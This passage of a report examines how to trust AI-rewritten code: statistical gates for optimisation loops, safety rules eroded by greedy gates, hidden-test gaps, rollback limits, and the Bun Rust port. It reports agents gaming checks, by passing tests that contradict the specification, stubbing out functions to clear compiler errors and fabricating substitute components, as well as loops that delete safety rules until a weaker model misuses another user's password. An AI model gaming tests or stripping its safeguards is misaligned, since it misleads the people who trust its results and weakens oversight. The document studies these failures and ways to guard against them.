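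Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in which a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation. When the program kept any change that did better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of runs kept at least one change that was not actually an improvement. With the error budget, no runs did, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% limit on each attempt also produced no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations than the error budget.

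In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Almost all the errors it prevented were edits with no effect, and the runs ended with worse results because the gate also rejected useful edits. One small improvement had a 29% chance of acceptance at a 5% limit, but under 5% at the limit for the tenth attempt.

Wu and colleagues also tested the gate on two candidates for a real image classifier. The first scored 11.7 points better on the images used to choose it and 11.9 points better on 25,000 fresh draws, so the gate accepted it. The second scored 0.4 points better on the images used to choose it but no better on fresh draws, and the gate rejected it.

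An error budget could require much less testing for code rewrites, because one differing output is enough to reject a candidate. Suppose a loop compares each candidate with the original on fresh random inputs, and its owner wants at most a 5% chance of ever keeping a rewrite that differs on at least one in 1,000 inputs. The first candidate would then have to match the original on about 3,700 inputs, and the fortieth on about 10,400. A fixed suite can't provide this guarantee however the budget is divided, because every attempt is tested on the same inputs.

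*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a log to this scheme, which records the result of each decision and the budget spent so that someone can audit the run later. The agent guides its search with tests it writes from a bug report, and the loop admits these tests only if they fail on the unrepaired code. Separate held-out tests measure the final result and never guide the search.

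### Safeguards that disappear one at a time

Better statistics don't help if the score leaves out something important. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied what happens to overlapping safeguards when a gate judges edits mainly by the number of tasks solved. They ran 411 loops, most of them with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent. In 393 loops, the proposed edit in each round was to delete one of the agent's written safety rules, and the gate accepted or rejected the deletion. In the other 18, a model could rewrite the instructions freely.

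In one test environment, the agent uses apps on behalf of a person and has notes containing passwords. Some tasks are traps in which a note holds another user's working password. Four rules guard against using it:

- label every note with its owner's name;
- use a password from a note only if it matches the requester's own;
- after logging in, check that the account is the requester's;
- use only the requester's passwords.

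With DeepSeek as the agent, either of the first two rules was enough by itself to prevent password misuse. The agent misused a password in about 69% of trap tasks with no rules, and in none with only the first rule.

Deleting a rule while another still provides the same protection changes almost nothing that a gate can observe. Such deletions caused new harm in only 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that removed the last effective protection. A batch of 40 tasks contained about four traps, so even a gate that checked all four for new harm would have detected the deletion of a redundant rule only about 6% of the time. After several such deletions, the next one can remove the agent's last effective protection.

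So and colleagues compared a greedy gate with a paired test, which runs both versions on the same tasks and accepts the new one only if its wins outnumber its losses by more than chance would explain. A loop counted as having lost its protection if it reached a set of rules under which the agent did harm in more than 5% of trap tasks. The second environment was a simulated computer service in which the agent had to clear out old data without deleting anything still in use.

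| Setting | Greedy loops that lost protection | Paired-test loops that lost protection |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, where deleting a rule barely affects the score | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Computer service, enough steps to follow every rule | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Computer service, too few steps to follow every rule | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

In the password tasks, the greedy gate accepted 48% of proposed deletions and the paired test accepted 4%. The greedy gate was mostly responding to noise, and its final versions solved slightly fewer ordinary tasks than the original. But the stricter paired test accepted a real improvement of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate.

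The result in the last row has a different cause. With so few steps, an agent that followed every rule solved 30% of ordinary tasks, while one with no rules solved all of them. Deleting a rule therefore produced a real gain in the score, which a significance test is designed to accept.

The paired test accepted more rule deletions with larger batches because it could detect smaller gains. The researchers varied the gain from removing the most important rule, which was to ask an entry's owner before deleting the entry.

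| Ordinary tasks lost by keeping the rule | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | not run | 0 of 6 lost protection | 5 of 6 |
| 8 points | not run | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15 points | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | not run |

The 120-task batches drew repeatedly from a small pool of tasks, so they support the direction of the effect better than its exact size.

The loss of redundancy became harmful when So and colleagues gave the finished instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. They looked only at password-task versions that were still safe with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, versions from the greedy gate and similar gates misused passwords in 30% of trap runs, compared with 0.4% for versions from the paired test. Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner labels, so the rules were not interchangeable for it as they were for DeepSeek. With two stronger models, the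 gap was only 2.5 points. The danger was therefore specific to switching to a model that follows the rules less reliably.

Checking more trap tasks helped only partly. A gate that examined 120 trap runs for each new version kept all six loops safe with DeepSeek, but one more deletion could have made five of the six final versions unsafe. With Qwen3-30B, the six final versions misused passwords in 21% of runs. Another gate removed each remaining rule in turn and required the agent to stay safe without it. Its final versions misused passwords in 4% of runs.

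So and colleagues registered 177 predictions before running the tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six could not be scored. Seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted. Of the other seven, three fell short of the predicted threshold but went in the predicted direction, two found a stronger effect than predicted, and two found that a gate that checked for harm protected less well than expected. The basic account of hidden deletions still holds despite these misses, but the predictions of when a particular gate will fail are less reliable. The loops proposed deletions far more often than an ordinary optimiser would, so the results don't show how quickly real systems lose safeguards.

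### The parallel with redundant checks in code

Ordinary programs contain overlapping safeguards too. Suppose an online shop checks that an order's quantity is positive both in the function that reads the web form and in the function that charges the card. A model told to remove redundancy deletes the second check. Orders placed through the form still get the same result, so all the tests that use the form pass. Later, a developer adds a file import feature that calls the charging function directly, and an imported order with a negative quantity produces a refund instead of a charge.

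This parallel is an inference, because the experiments concerned written instructions that a model may fail to follow, while a check in code runs whenever the program reaches it. In code, the later change that exposes the loss would be a new caller or a fault in the other check. Some direct evidence that models remove such code comes from a 2026 study, cited by So and colleagues, in which repeated refinement by language models could delete validation logic without triggering a warning from a code scanner.

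The shop's rewrite is semantically equivalent to the original if the stated domain is orders placed through the form, so comparing the two programs on a billion generated orders from that domain would find no difference. Line coverage would not help either, since the second check runs on every order even though it never rejects one. A mutation tool that disabled the check would produce a program with identical output, and the tester might drop that mutant from the score as equivalent. A test that calls the charging function directly with a quantity of −1 would catch the deletion. Running the form's tests with the first check switched off would also catch it, and is the same idea as removing each safety rule in turn.

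### Passing the visible tests without doing the task

The gates so far were vulnerable to luck and to gaps in what they measured, but an agent can also fit its work to the tests it sees. Zhong and colleagues gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written description they had been told to follow, so an agent could pass only by violating the description. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted one another. It passed only 2.9% of smaller, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer.

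These are 2025 models, and the rates depended heavily on the instructions. When agents could stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A similar situation arises in a rewriting loop when the suite contains a test that no faithful rewrite can pass. If nobody has found that test by running the suite on the old code, an option to stop gives the model an alternative to forcing the test to pass.

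Agents that set up software sometimes pass the checks in a related way. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the tests passed only because the agent had made its own substitute for a missing component. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but did not prevent it.

In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 systems, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel, using a description and visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the pass rate for Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap was usually wider for larger systems. The largest gap was 21 points among systems whose reference version had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100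 points among those with over 25,000.

Most of the gap was not deliberate, although Zhao and colleagues call all of it "reward hacking". Their inspection found that outright exploits were rare and that features which failed to work together were much more common. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming. But for someone deciding whether to trust a pass, an honest mistake can be as damaging as a deliberate exploit.

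More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and selecting by visible score sometimes made the result worse. In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search loop instead selected a later program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 for a database but increased it by 25 points for the compiler task.

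These agents started almost from nothing, while a model that rewrites a program has existing code that shows how the features fit together. The gap is therefore probably smaller for a rewrite that changes one function at a time. Translating a whole system into another language is closer to what Zhao and colleagues tested, and a suite that checks each feature separately would be weak evidence for that kind of rewrite.

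## What snapshots and retained originals can and cannot undo

A faulty rewrite that passes its tests goes into use, and the harm it does depends partly on what its owner can restore. Programmers use "rollback" to mean discarding a candidate before release, returning to the old code after release, or restoring data. A system that does one of these well may be unable to do the others.

### Three operations called rollback

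In the keep-or-revert loop, discarding a candidate means restoring the previous code. This requires a copy of that code and an isolated place to run the tests. If the tests write to a real database or send real emails, deleting the candidate undoes neither. Copying the files back may not be enough either. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a way to save and restore the isolated environments in which agents run code, reports that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset a project's files but not the memory of running programs. A test server that has loaded the rejected version could therefore keep running it.

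Returning to old code after release works only if somebody notices the fault, the old version still runs, and it can read the current data. If the rewrite has been saving dates in a new format, the old code may crash on them. The command for going back can also remove the wrong change once other people have worked on the code. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with Git, the usual tool for storing versions of code. After an agent saved a change and a colleague saved another, the command to go back one step removed the colleague's change from the saved history and left the agent's in place.

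Restoring data is usually the hardest of the three. Waghmare and Sufi list three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever restores it has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Restoring a shop's order database from a backup can meet the first two requirements, but not the third once customers have received their invoices.

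### Recovery blocks

Computer scientists studied automatic restoration long before language models wrote code. In a 1975 paper, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (reprinted 1978), Brian Randell described the recovery block, which was meant to cope with design faults left in finished software as well as with failing hardware. It works like this on each call:

1. Save the state. In practice, the system records the old value of each variable just before the program first changes it.
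2. Run the primary version of the operation.
3. Apply an acceptance test to the result.
4. If the result passes, continue with the rest of the program. If it fails, or the version crashes or takes too long, restore the saved state, run an alternate (a differently designed version of the same operation) and test again.
5. If no version passes, report a failure to the surrounding program, which may have a recovery block of its own.

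The next call starts with the primary version again. The alternate replaces the primary only for the input that caused the trouble, until a person can diagnose and repair the fault, as Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) explain in a survey of computer reliability.

A fixed suite runs once before release and compares outputs with stored answers, so its check can be exact, but only on the stored inputs. An acceptance test runs on every live call, including calls with unforeseen inputs. It has no stored answers for those inputs, so it normally checks some general property of the result. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, gives the example of a sorting routine whose acceptance test checks that the items are in order and that their sum has not changed. This test would accept a routine that turned (4, 1) into (2, 3). For the midpoint function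 from earlier sections, a natural test is that the result lies between a and b. On the pair (10, 3), the old code gives 6 and the rewrite gives 7, and both pass.

Melliar-Smith also calculated how reliable a recovery block is when its test is imperfect. Let f be the probability that a version gives a wrong result, and g the probability that the test misses it. A version then produces an undetected error with probability gf and a detected one with probability d = (1 − g)f. For a block with N versions and no smaller blocks inside it, the chance of accepting a wrong result is

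gf(1 + d + d² + … + d^(N−1)) ≈ gf,

and the chance that no version passes is d^N. Suppose that each version is wrong on one call in 1,000, and that the test misses a tenth of the errors and never rejects a correct result.

| Versions in the block | Wrong results accepted per million calls | Calls per million on which no version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.0007 |

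Adding alternates almost eliminates the calls that end without an answer, but it does not reduce the wrong answers that pass the test. Those become rarer only if the test improves or the versions make fewer mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the versions and the test fail independently. Melliar-Smith considered this unrealistic for some faults, such as a basic design error that affects every version and the test, and concluded that recovery blocks alone could not make flight-control software reliable enough. But the report also includes a suggestion from NASA staff that closely resembles keeping the original. Developers would permanently keep the first, thoroughly checked version of a program and its acceptance test. They would use an improved version only as the primary, and the original would take over whenever the improved version failed the test.

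A recovery block can restore variables, but it cannot undo printing. Shrivastava and Akinpelu (1985), in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks*, therefore recommend keeping irreversible operations, such as input and output, outside the block. The program can then wait to print a result until it has passed the test. A wrong result that passes still gets printed, and this kind of error is the hardest to trace because, unlike a wrongly rejected result, it leaves no rejection in the log. Randell and colleagues warn that damage can spread for a long time before anyone detects the error.

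### A false accept found after 30 days

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off orders of 100 items or more. A model rewrites the pricing function and accidentally changes "at least 100" to "more than 100". The suite tests orders of 50 and 150 items, so the rewrite passes. The shop takes 1,000 orders a day, and four of them are for exactly 100 items at $5 each. Each of those four customers pays $500 instead of $450.

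| Day | Event | Wrong orders by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The shop backs up its database and releases the rewrite overnight | 0 |
| 1 | The first wrong invoices go out by email | 4 |
| 12 | One of the overcharged customers returns 20 items and gets back $100 instead of $90 | 48 |
| 28 | The shop files a sales tax return based on the wrong totals | 112 |
| 30 | A customer complains, and the shop restores the old function that night | 120 |

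Restoring the function takes a few minutes, and the next customer who orders 100 items gets the discount. The 120 wrong records, the invoices, the tax return and about $6,000 in overcharges all remain. Restoring the database from day 0 would remove the wrong records, but it would also delete 29,880 correct orders, and the customers would still have their invoices.

The shop has to repair the records one by one instead, allowing for whatever has happened to each order since. A script that refunds $50 on every affected order would overpay the customer who returned 20 items. After the return, that customer had paid $400 but should have paid $360, assuming that a partial return doesn't cancel the discount, so the shop owes $40.

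Other programs may also have used the wrong data. If the accounting program has already read the orders, returning only the order database to day 0 means the two no longer match. The accounting program, and any program that has exchanged data with it since, must then go back too. In the worst case, every program has to return to its starting point. This is called the domino effect, a name that *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) traces to the 1975 paper. The usual protection is to plan in advance which programs will save their states together. One owner can arrange this for a few of its own programs but cannot include customers and tax offices.

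### Undo for software agents

AI agents that edit files and use online services face the same problems, and researchers have recently tested several ways to undo their mistakes. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a text file, and in eight cases another edit followed before the undo. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later edit in all eight. A three-way merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in different paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The cases were small variations on two situations, so they show how the methods behave but not how often conflicts occur in practice.

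*EvoUndo* (2026) reports a larger comparison in which a system had to undo the first of two changes to an agent's harness while keeping the second.

| What the system saved | Success when the changes affected different parts | Success when both affected the same part |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Only the values that the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |

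The zeros follow from the design of the task, since restoring everything always removes the second change. The 159 is more informative because it shows that careful saving often isn't enough when later work builds on the same data, as the partial return did in the shop. *EvoUndo* also introduces a tool for which a language model writes a special undo program, but it never succeeded on a task where the simpler method of saving only the touched values had failed.

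Restoring an agent's files doesn't undo its effects outside its own environment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a stuck agent return to an earlier point in its work, with its files and its record of the task restored to match. Agents with this option completed more long engineering tasks than agents that could only carry on or start again. The system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, but it avoids repeating them because it restores earlier steps from a log instead of running them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, warns that a restart can duplicate such effects, for example by paying a bill twice. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any rollback mechanism.

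Some irreversible effects can still be offset. In 1987, database researchers proposed the saga, which splits a long operation into steps and pairs each with a compensating action, such as a refund for a charge. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also relies on it but acknowledges that an email cannot be unsent and that, when several agents work at once, compensating for one agent's step may require coordination with the others. Compensation also needs a trigger. Every step in the shop appeared to succeed, so a saga would not have refunded anybody before the complaint on day 30.

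### Why some faults appear late

A fault can stay hidden until a user supplies a particular input, or until a programmer adds code that depends on something the rewrite removed. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, describe an example of the second kind. They gave coding agents 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks. In one sequence, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which lacks the older function `xrange`. The project's developers had defined `xrange` once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised.

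Both solutions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later changes from the project's history added code that used `xrange`. The agent completed the third task with the developers' solution, but with its own earlier solution, eight of the task's ten tests failed because names such as `xrange` were undefined. Returning to the code from before the first task would not have helped, because that code didn't work with Python 3 either.

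The study as a whole gives less reason to worry about changes that pass. Pan and colleagues ran each later task twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Tasks | All tests passed at the end, from developers' code | All tests passed at the end, from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
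| Failed some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |

When an agent's earlier work had passed its tests, it was about as good a starting point as the developers'. The damage came from changes that already failed tests the agent couldn't see. A keep-or-revert policy that ran those tests would have rejected the changes immediately. The scheduling library is therefore an example of a problem discovered late, after the tests had passed, and the study doesn't establish how common such cases are.

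*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) studies defects that were discovered late, using 492 pairs of real code changes in which the second change repaired a defect from the first. When agents did the first task themselves, they completed it without introducing the defect only 14.8% of the time on average, although they could often fix such a defect once they knew about it. The developers had missed these defects too, so the figure applies to defects that are unusually hard to catch, not to ordinary work.

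A later edit can also remove a fault by chance before anyone finds it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* allows for this when it follows faults through later changes to a project. If someone had replaced the shop's pricing function on day 20 for another reason, the overcharging would have stopped, but the shop might never have learned that 80 orders were wrong.

### What a retained original adds

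A retained original, unlike stored recordings, can supply the expected output for an input that nobody considered before release. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) turned recordings of six agent failures into tests, then planted 192 faults in the code that was supposed to prevent those failures. The tests caught 51 and missed 141. No test based on those recordings could have caught 110 of the missed faults, because the recorded input either never reached the altered code or led to the same decision as before. With a working original, a tester can choose new inputs and compare the outputs of the original and the rewrite.

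Keeping the original also helps with repairs. The shop could run the old pricing function on all 30,000 orders and list those where the price differs, which would find the 120 wrong ones even if nobody understood the fault. In the meantime, the old function could handle new orders. The original also remains a fixed point of comparison after many rewrites, which guards against gradual drift.

All this works only if the original still runs and is still the right standard. The original may contain bugs that the rewrite fixed. Reverting Bloch's repair to binary search, for example, would bring back the crash on very large lists. Returning to C from a Rust translation could also restore memory errors that attackers can exploit.

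The surrounding system also changes. Suppose the shop starts selling in euros two months after the rewrite and adds a currency field to each order. The old function might crash on the new field or ignore it and charge the wrong amount. Someone can make the same change in both versions, but that takes work, and a mistake in the original would make it an unreliable standard for comparison. Chawla and Koul point out that replaying a recorded step is faithful only if its output depends only on the recorded input. Rerunning an original on old inputs has a similar limit. To recalculate an order from day 5, the pricing function needs the prices from day 5.

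The original and the rewrite may also fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. On a million test inputs, programs failed together far more often than they would have if failures were independent. A translation is likely to be even less independent, because the model works directly from the old code and is supposed to reproduce its behaviour. Comparing the two versions can't reveal a fault they share. Such faults matter if the owner expects the original to give a correct answer whenever the rewrite fails, though not for deciding whether the rewrite preserved behaviour, since the old behaviour is the standard for that.

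Keeping the original does not make the rewrite more likely to be correct. If 7.2% of kept rewrites are wrong, as in the calculation based on the refactoring experiment, an owner who saves the originals of 100 rewritten functions still has about seven wrong functions in use. The original helps once someone finds the fault. The shop was overcharging its customers by $200 a day, so if a programmer would have needed five days to correct the new function, switching back to the old one on day 30 saved customers $1,000. The switch did not recover the $6,000 they had already overpaid. To reduce that amount, someone would have had to compare the two versions on real orders before day 30.

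## What happened when large AI rewrites were put into use

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code for release and runs tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), written by Bun's creator, describes how language models translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust over 11 days in May 2026. The new version passed Bun's existing tests, but the team later found 19 things that the rewrite had broken.

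Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there. A pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced much of the translation. Sumner's account is therefore Anthropic's description of its own products, though it includes enough code and test logs for outsiders to check parts of it.

### The port and its tests

Sumner wanted to get rid of memory bugs. Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves, and Bun also has to work with JavaScript, which releases memory automatically. This combination kept producing leaks and crashes. Rust releases memory when a value goes out of scope, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such crashes. The plan was to translate the Zig code mechanically, keeping its structure and changing as little behaviour as possible. Bun's test suite could check both versions because it is written in TypeScript and doesn't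 depend on the language Bun is written in.

After about three hours of discussion with Sumner, Claude wrote a guide to expressing Zig patterns in Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated the 1,448 files. One copy wrote a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it.

About two minutes into the full run, agents that shared a directory began disrupting one another's work by restoring old code with Git commands that set aside or discard uncommitted changes. Sumner banned those commands, and from then on the agents mostly fixed failing code instead of reverting it.

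The finished translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty function with a stub, which compiles but doesn't do what the function is meant to do. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the stubs stopped appearing within hours.

The first run on Bun's test servers failed in 972 test files, and two days later 23 were still failing. On 14 May, the whole suite passed on six platforms, two each for Linux, macOS and Windows. On Debian Linux alone, it ran 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions (individual checks of a result). Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were actually running.

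These tests were not held out, because the agents had used their failure messages for most of a week. Sumner's log covers 135 builds that ran tests. At least two builds before the final one had passed on all six platforms, but the four immediately before it failed on all six. The code was still changing, so a new failure could have come from a new mistake or a flaky test, and the log doesn't show which.

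Sumner merged the new code after the final build passed. That result gave them enough confidence to commit to the rewrite, but not to release it.

### Mistakes that the tests missed

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the Zig version but failed in the Rust one) and had fixed them all. According to Sumner, most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

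One regression affected the development server, which updates a web page as a programmer edits its source. The Zig code, simplified, was `assert(insertStale(file) == index)`, which adds a file to the server's record of what to update, then checks that the file has the expected position. The Rust version was `debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)`.

Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument in every build. Here the argument was a call that added a file to a record. The compiler removes Rust's `debug_assert!` macro, including the call inside it, from the release builds that users receive. The file was therefore never added to the record, and some pages built with React failed after an edit.

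A test that opened such a page in the release build, edited a file and checked that the page updated would have caught this bug. The same test would have passed on a debug build, which developers use while working, and coverage measured there would have counted the faulty line as tested.

Another regression made Bun's `Blob.text()` function crash on UTF-16 input with an odd number of bytes. UTF-16 stores text in two-byte units, so such input has one byte left over. The Zig code halved the length and rounded down, which ignored the extra byte. The Rust code called a library function, `bytemuck::cast_slice`, that panics (stops the program with an error) when the bytes don't divide evenly. The fix made the Rust code ignore the extra byte too.

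One short test vector would have been enough to expose the crash. The bytes `FF FE 41 00 42` consist of a UTF-16 marker, the letter A and a leftover byte, and the expected answer is "A". Random testing could easily miss the crash, because a random byte string starts with that marker only once in 65,536 times. If half of those strings have an odd length, it takes about 390,000 random strings to have a 95% chance of a crash. If the generator started every string with the marker, five strings would give about the same chance.

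Another mistake appeared only in projects with very many long filenames. Bun keeps these filenames in blocks of memory, and the port contained a placeholder block size of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Exceeding the limit triggered an indexing error that the port had copied from Zig. Rust's bounds check stopped the program, whereas Bun's Zig releases for macOS and Linux had no such check and would have written past the end of the array. A test would have needed more than 270,272 long filenames to expose the lower limit.

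A smaller fault made an update command display the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. The Rust version processed colour markers after inserting the name, instead of before as the Zig version did, so it misread a character at the end of a hyperlink. A recording of the command's exact output, including the hyperlink, would have caught this.

The reviewing copies of Claude caught other mistakes before the merge. In one, the new code scheduled a connection for a library to close later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled, and whether a test exposed the fault could have depended on timing.

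### Why strict equivalence was not the goal

Sumner also reports that the first Rust release fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig version, ranging from memory leaks to help text in the wrong colour. One leak lost about 3 MB every time a program used Bun to bundle a project. After 2,000 builds of the same project, the Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB. If memory use is among the observables, the two versions are not equivalent, and the rewrite was partly intended to make them differ in this way.

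Before the merge, one test failed because the new Rust code successfully parsed input that was supposed to cause an error. The test gave Bun's parser for TOML, a configuration file format, 25,000 tables nested inside one another. The old Zig parser failed on this input because it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. The Rust compiler lets parts of a function reuse stack space, so the new parser had enough to finish and return a value.

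This is a change in behaviour on an input the suite covers. But judging by its name, the test is meant to check that deep nesting doesn't crash Bun, and the new parser didn't crash. Since the suite later passed with no test skipped or deleted, somebody must have edited this test or changed the code, but Sumner doesn't say which. A suite with edited tests is no longer strictly fixed, even if every edit was reasonable.

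The team was therefore deciding which differences to accept. It found 19 that it judged harmful (the regressions) and 128 that it judged beneficial (the fixes). There may be others that nobody has noticed. Not every fix came from the translation, because the team spent weeks improving the Rust version before it published these figures.

### Fuzzing, security reviews and unsafe code

After the merge, the team began fuzzing every parser in Bun around the clock, favouring inputs that reached new parts of the code. By July, the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests. Sumner doesn't say how many of the bugs came from the port.

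The 100 billion runs don't show that the parsers match the Zig versions, because Sumner describes a search for bugs, not a comparison of outputs. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss a parser that returned the wrong value. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these runs either, because the inputs were selected for coverage, not sampled randomly from real use.

The team also completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), an outside digest of Bun's code changes, reports that the team patched 36 reachable security issues in the week of the merge. The digest doesn't say whether the port introduced these issues or carried them over from the old code.

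Some of the new code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, which permit operations that the Rust compiler cannot check. When Sumner published the account, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in such blocks, often for a single call into a C or C++ library. Unsafe code is unsound if ordinary code that uses it can trigger undefined behaviour.

Bun itself had a confirmed defect of this general kind. *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), another digest, reports that Sumner committed a fix for undefined behaviour in `HiveArray`, one of Bun's internal collections, within three days of the merge. The problem was aliasing, in which code reaches the same memory through references that Rust requires to be separate. The compiler relies on that rule when it optimises, so code that breaks it may pass every test today and fail after a compiler update. The same commit added a way to run parts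 of Bun under Miri, a tool that detects such violations while Rust code runs.

### From the merge to a stable release

The team first released the port as a canary, a preview that users choose to install. From 17 June, Anthropic shipped it inside Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by searching an installed copy of Claude Code. The copy contained the version number 1.4.0, which Bun had not yet released, and the names of 563 Rust files.

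Sumner writes that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". This is good evidence against frequent crashes in the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but weaker evidence against silent errors, which users are less likely to notice or report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Version 1.3.14, the last in Zig |
| 14 May | Merge of the Rust port |
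| 17 June | Claude Code begins shipping the port |
| 8 July | Sumner reports 19 known regressions, all fixed |
| 20 August | Version 1.4.0, the first stable release in Rust |
| 4 September | Version 1.4.1, with fixes for 202 issues |
| 5 September | Version 1.4.2, with fixes for two regressions from 1.4.1 |
| 10 October | Version 1.4.3, with fixes for 166 issues |
| By 30 October | Version 1.4.4, with fixes from October security advisories |

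The stable release came later than planned. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists a series of missed dates starting with 7 July. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that open pull requests from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Piirainen later counted more than 5,000 open pull requests in all. These figures measure the backlog of proposed work, not the number of faults in the port, since a pull request can also add a feature or fix an old bug.

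The release notes don't count the port's faults either. The announcement *Bun 1.4* (2026) mentions more than 2,900 fixed issues, but that figure covers everything since version 1.3.0, including work done before the port. The totals in *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) and *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) include more than translation mistakes. Two of the October security fixes, an updated decompression component and the removal of a compromised root certificate, have no obvious connection to the port. Allam (2026) mentions both in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, which announced that the hosting company Trigger.dev was offering version 1.4.4 to its customers.

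Ordinary changes after the port also introduced bugs. *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) came out one day after 1.4.1 to fix two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. One regression could give two variables in a bundled program the same name, which made some programs fail to load and could make others compute wrong values. A bug in the Rust version therefore did not necessarily come from the rewrite.

Some independent evidence comes from a Japanese programming blog, in エンジニアノート's *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a log of moving two small projects from version 1.3.14 to 1.4.4. Four things broke:

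- a web server method called `writeHeader` no longer existed;
- reading from a paused data stream returned one piece of the data instead of everything waiting;
- a type of string from C code no longer exposed its memory address;
- Bun rejected a loosely written configuration file that it used to accept.

Three of these changes produce an error or prevent the old code from working. The change to streams is more dangerous because a program that reads only once can continue with only part of its data. Bun's release notes list deliberate breaking changes, so these four may not be translation mistakes. The log records what an upgrade involved for one user, but two projects with few tests are not enough to establish how common such problems were.

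The last Zig version was a usable fallback, and the log's author was still running it for comparison in November. But it has none of the repairs made since May, and switching back to it, or to any retained original, can't undo what a faulty version has already done.

### Was the test suite good enough?

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to using the suite as evidence. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he points out that the same suite had missed the Zig code's many memory bugs, which led to the rewrite. He asks why anyone should trust it to find bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust.

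A test suite that misses a program's old bugs can still catch changes in its behaviour. But many of Bun's old bugs appeared only with unusual timing or in rarely used error handling, and tests that never create those conditions would miss new bugs there too. The 19 regressions support Kelley on this point.

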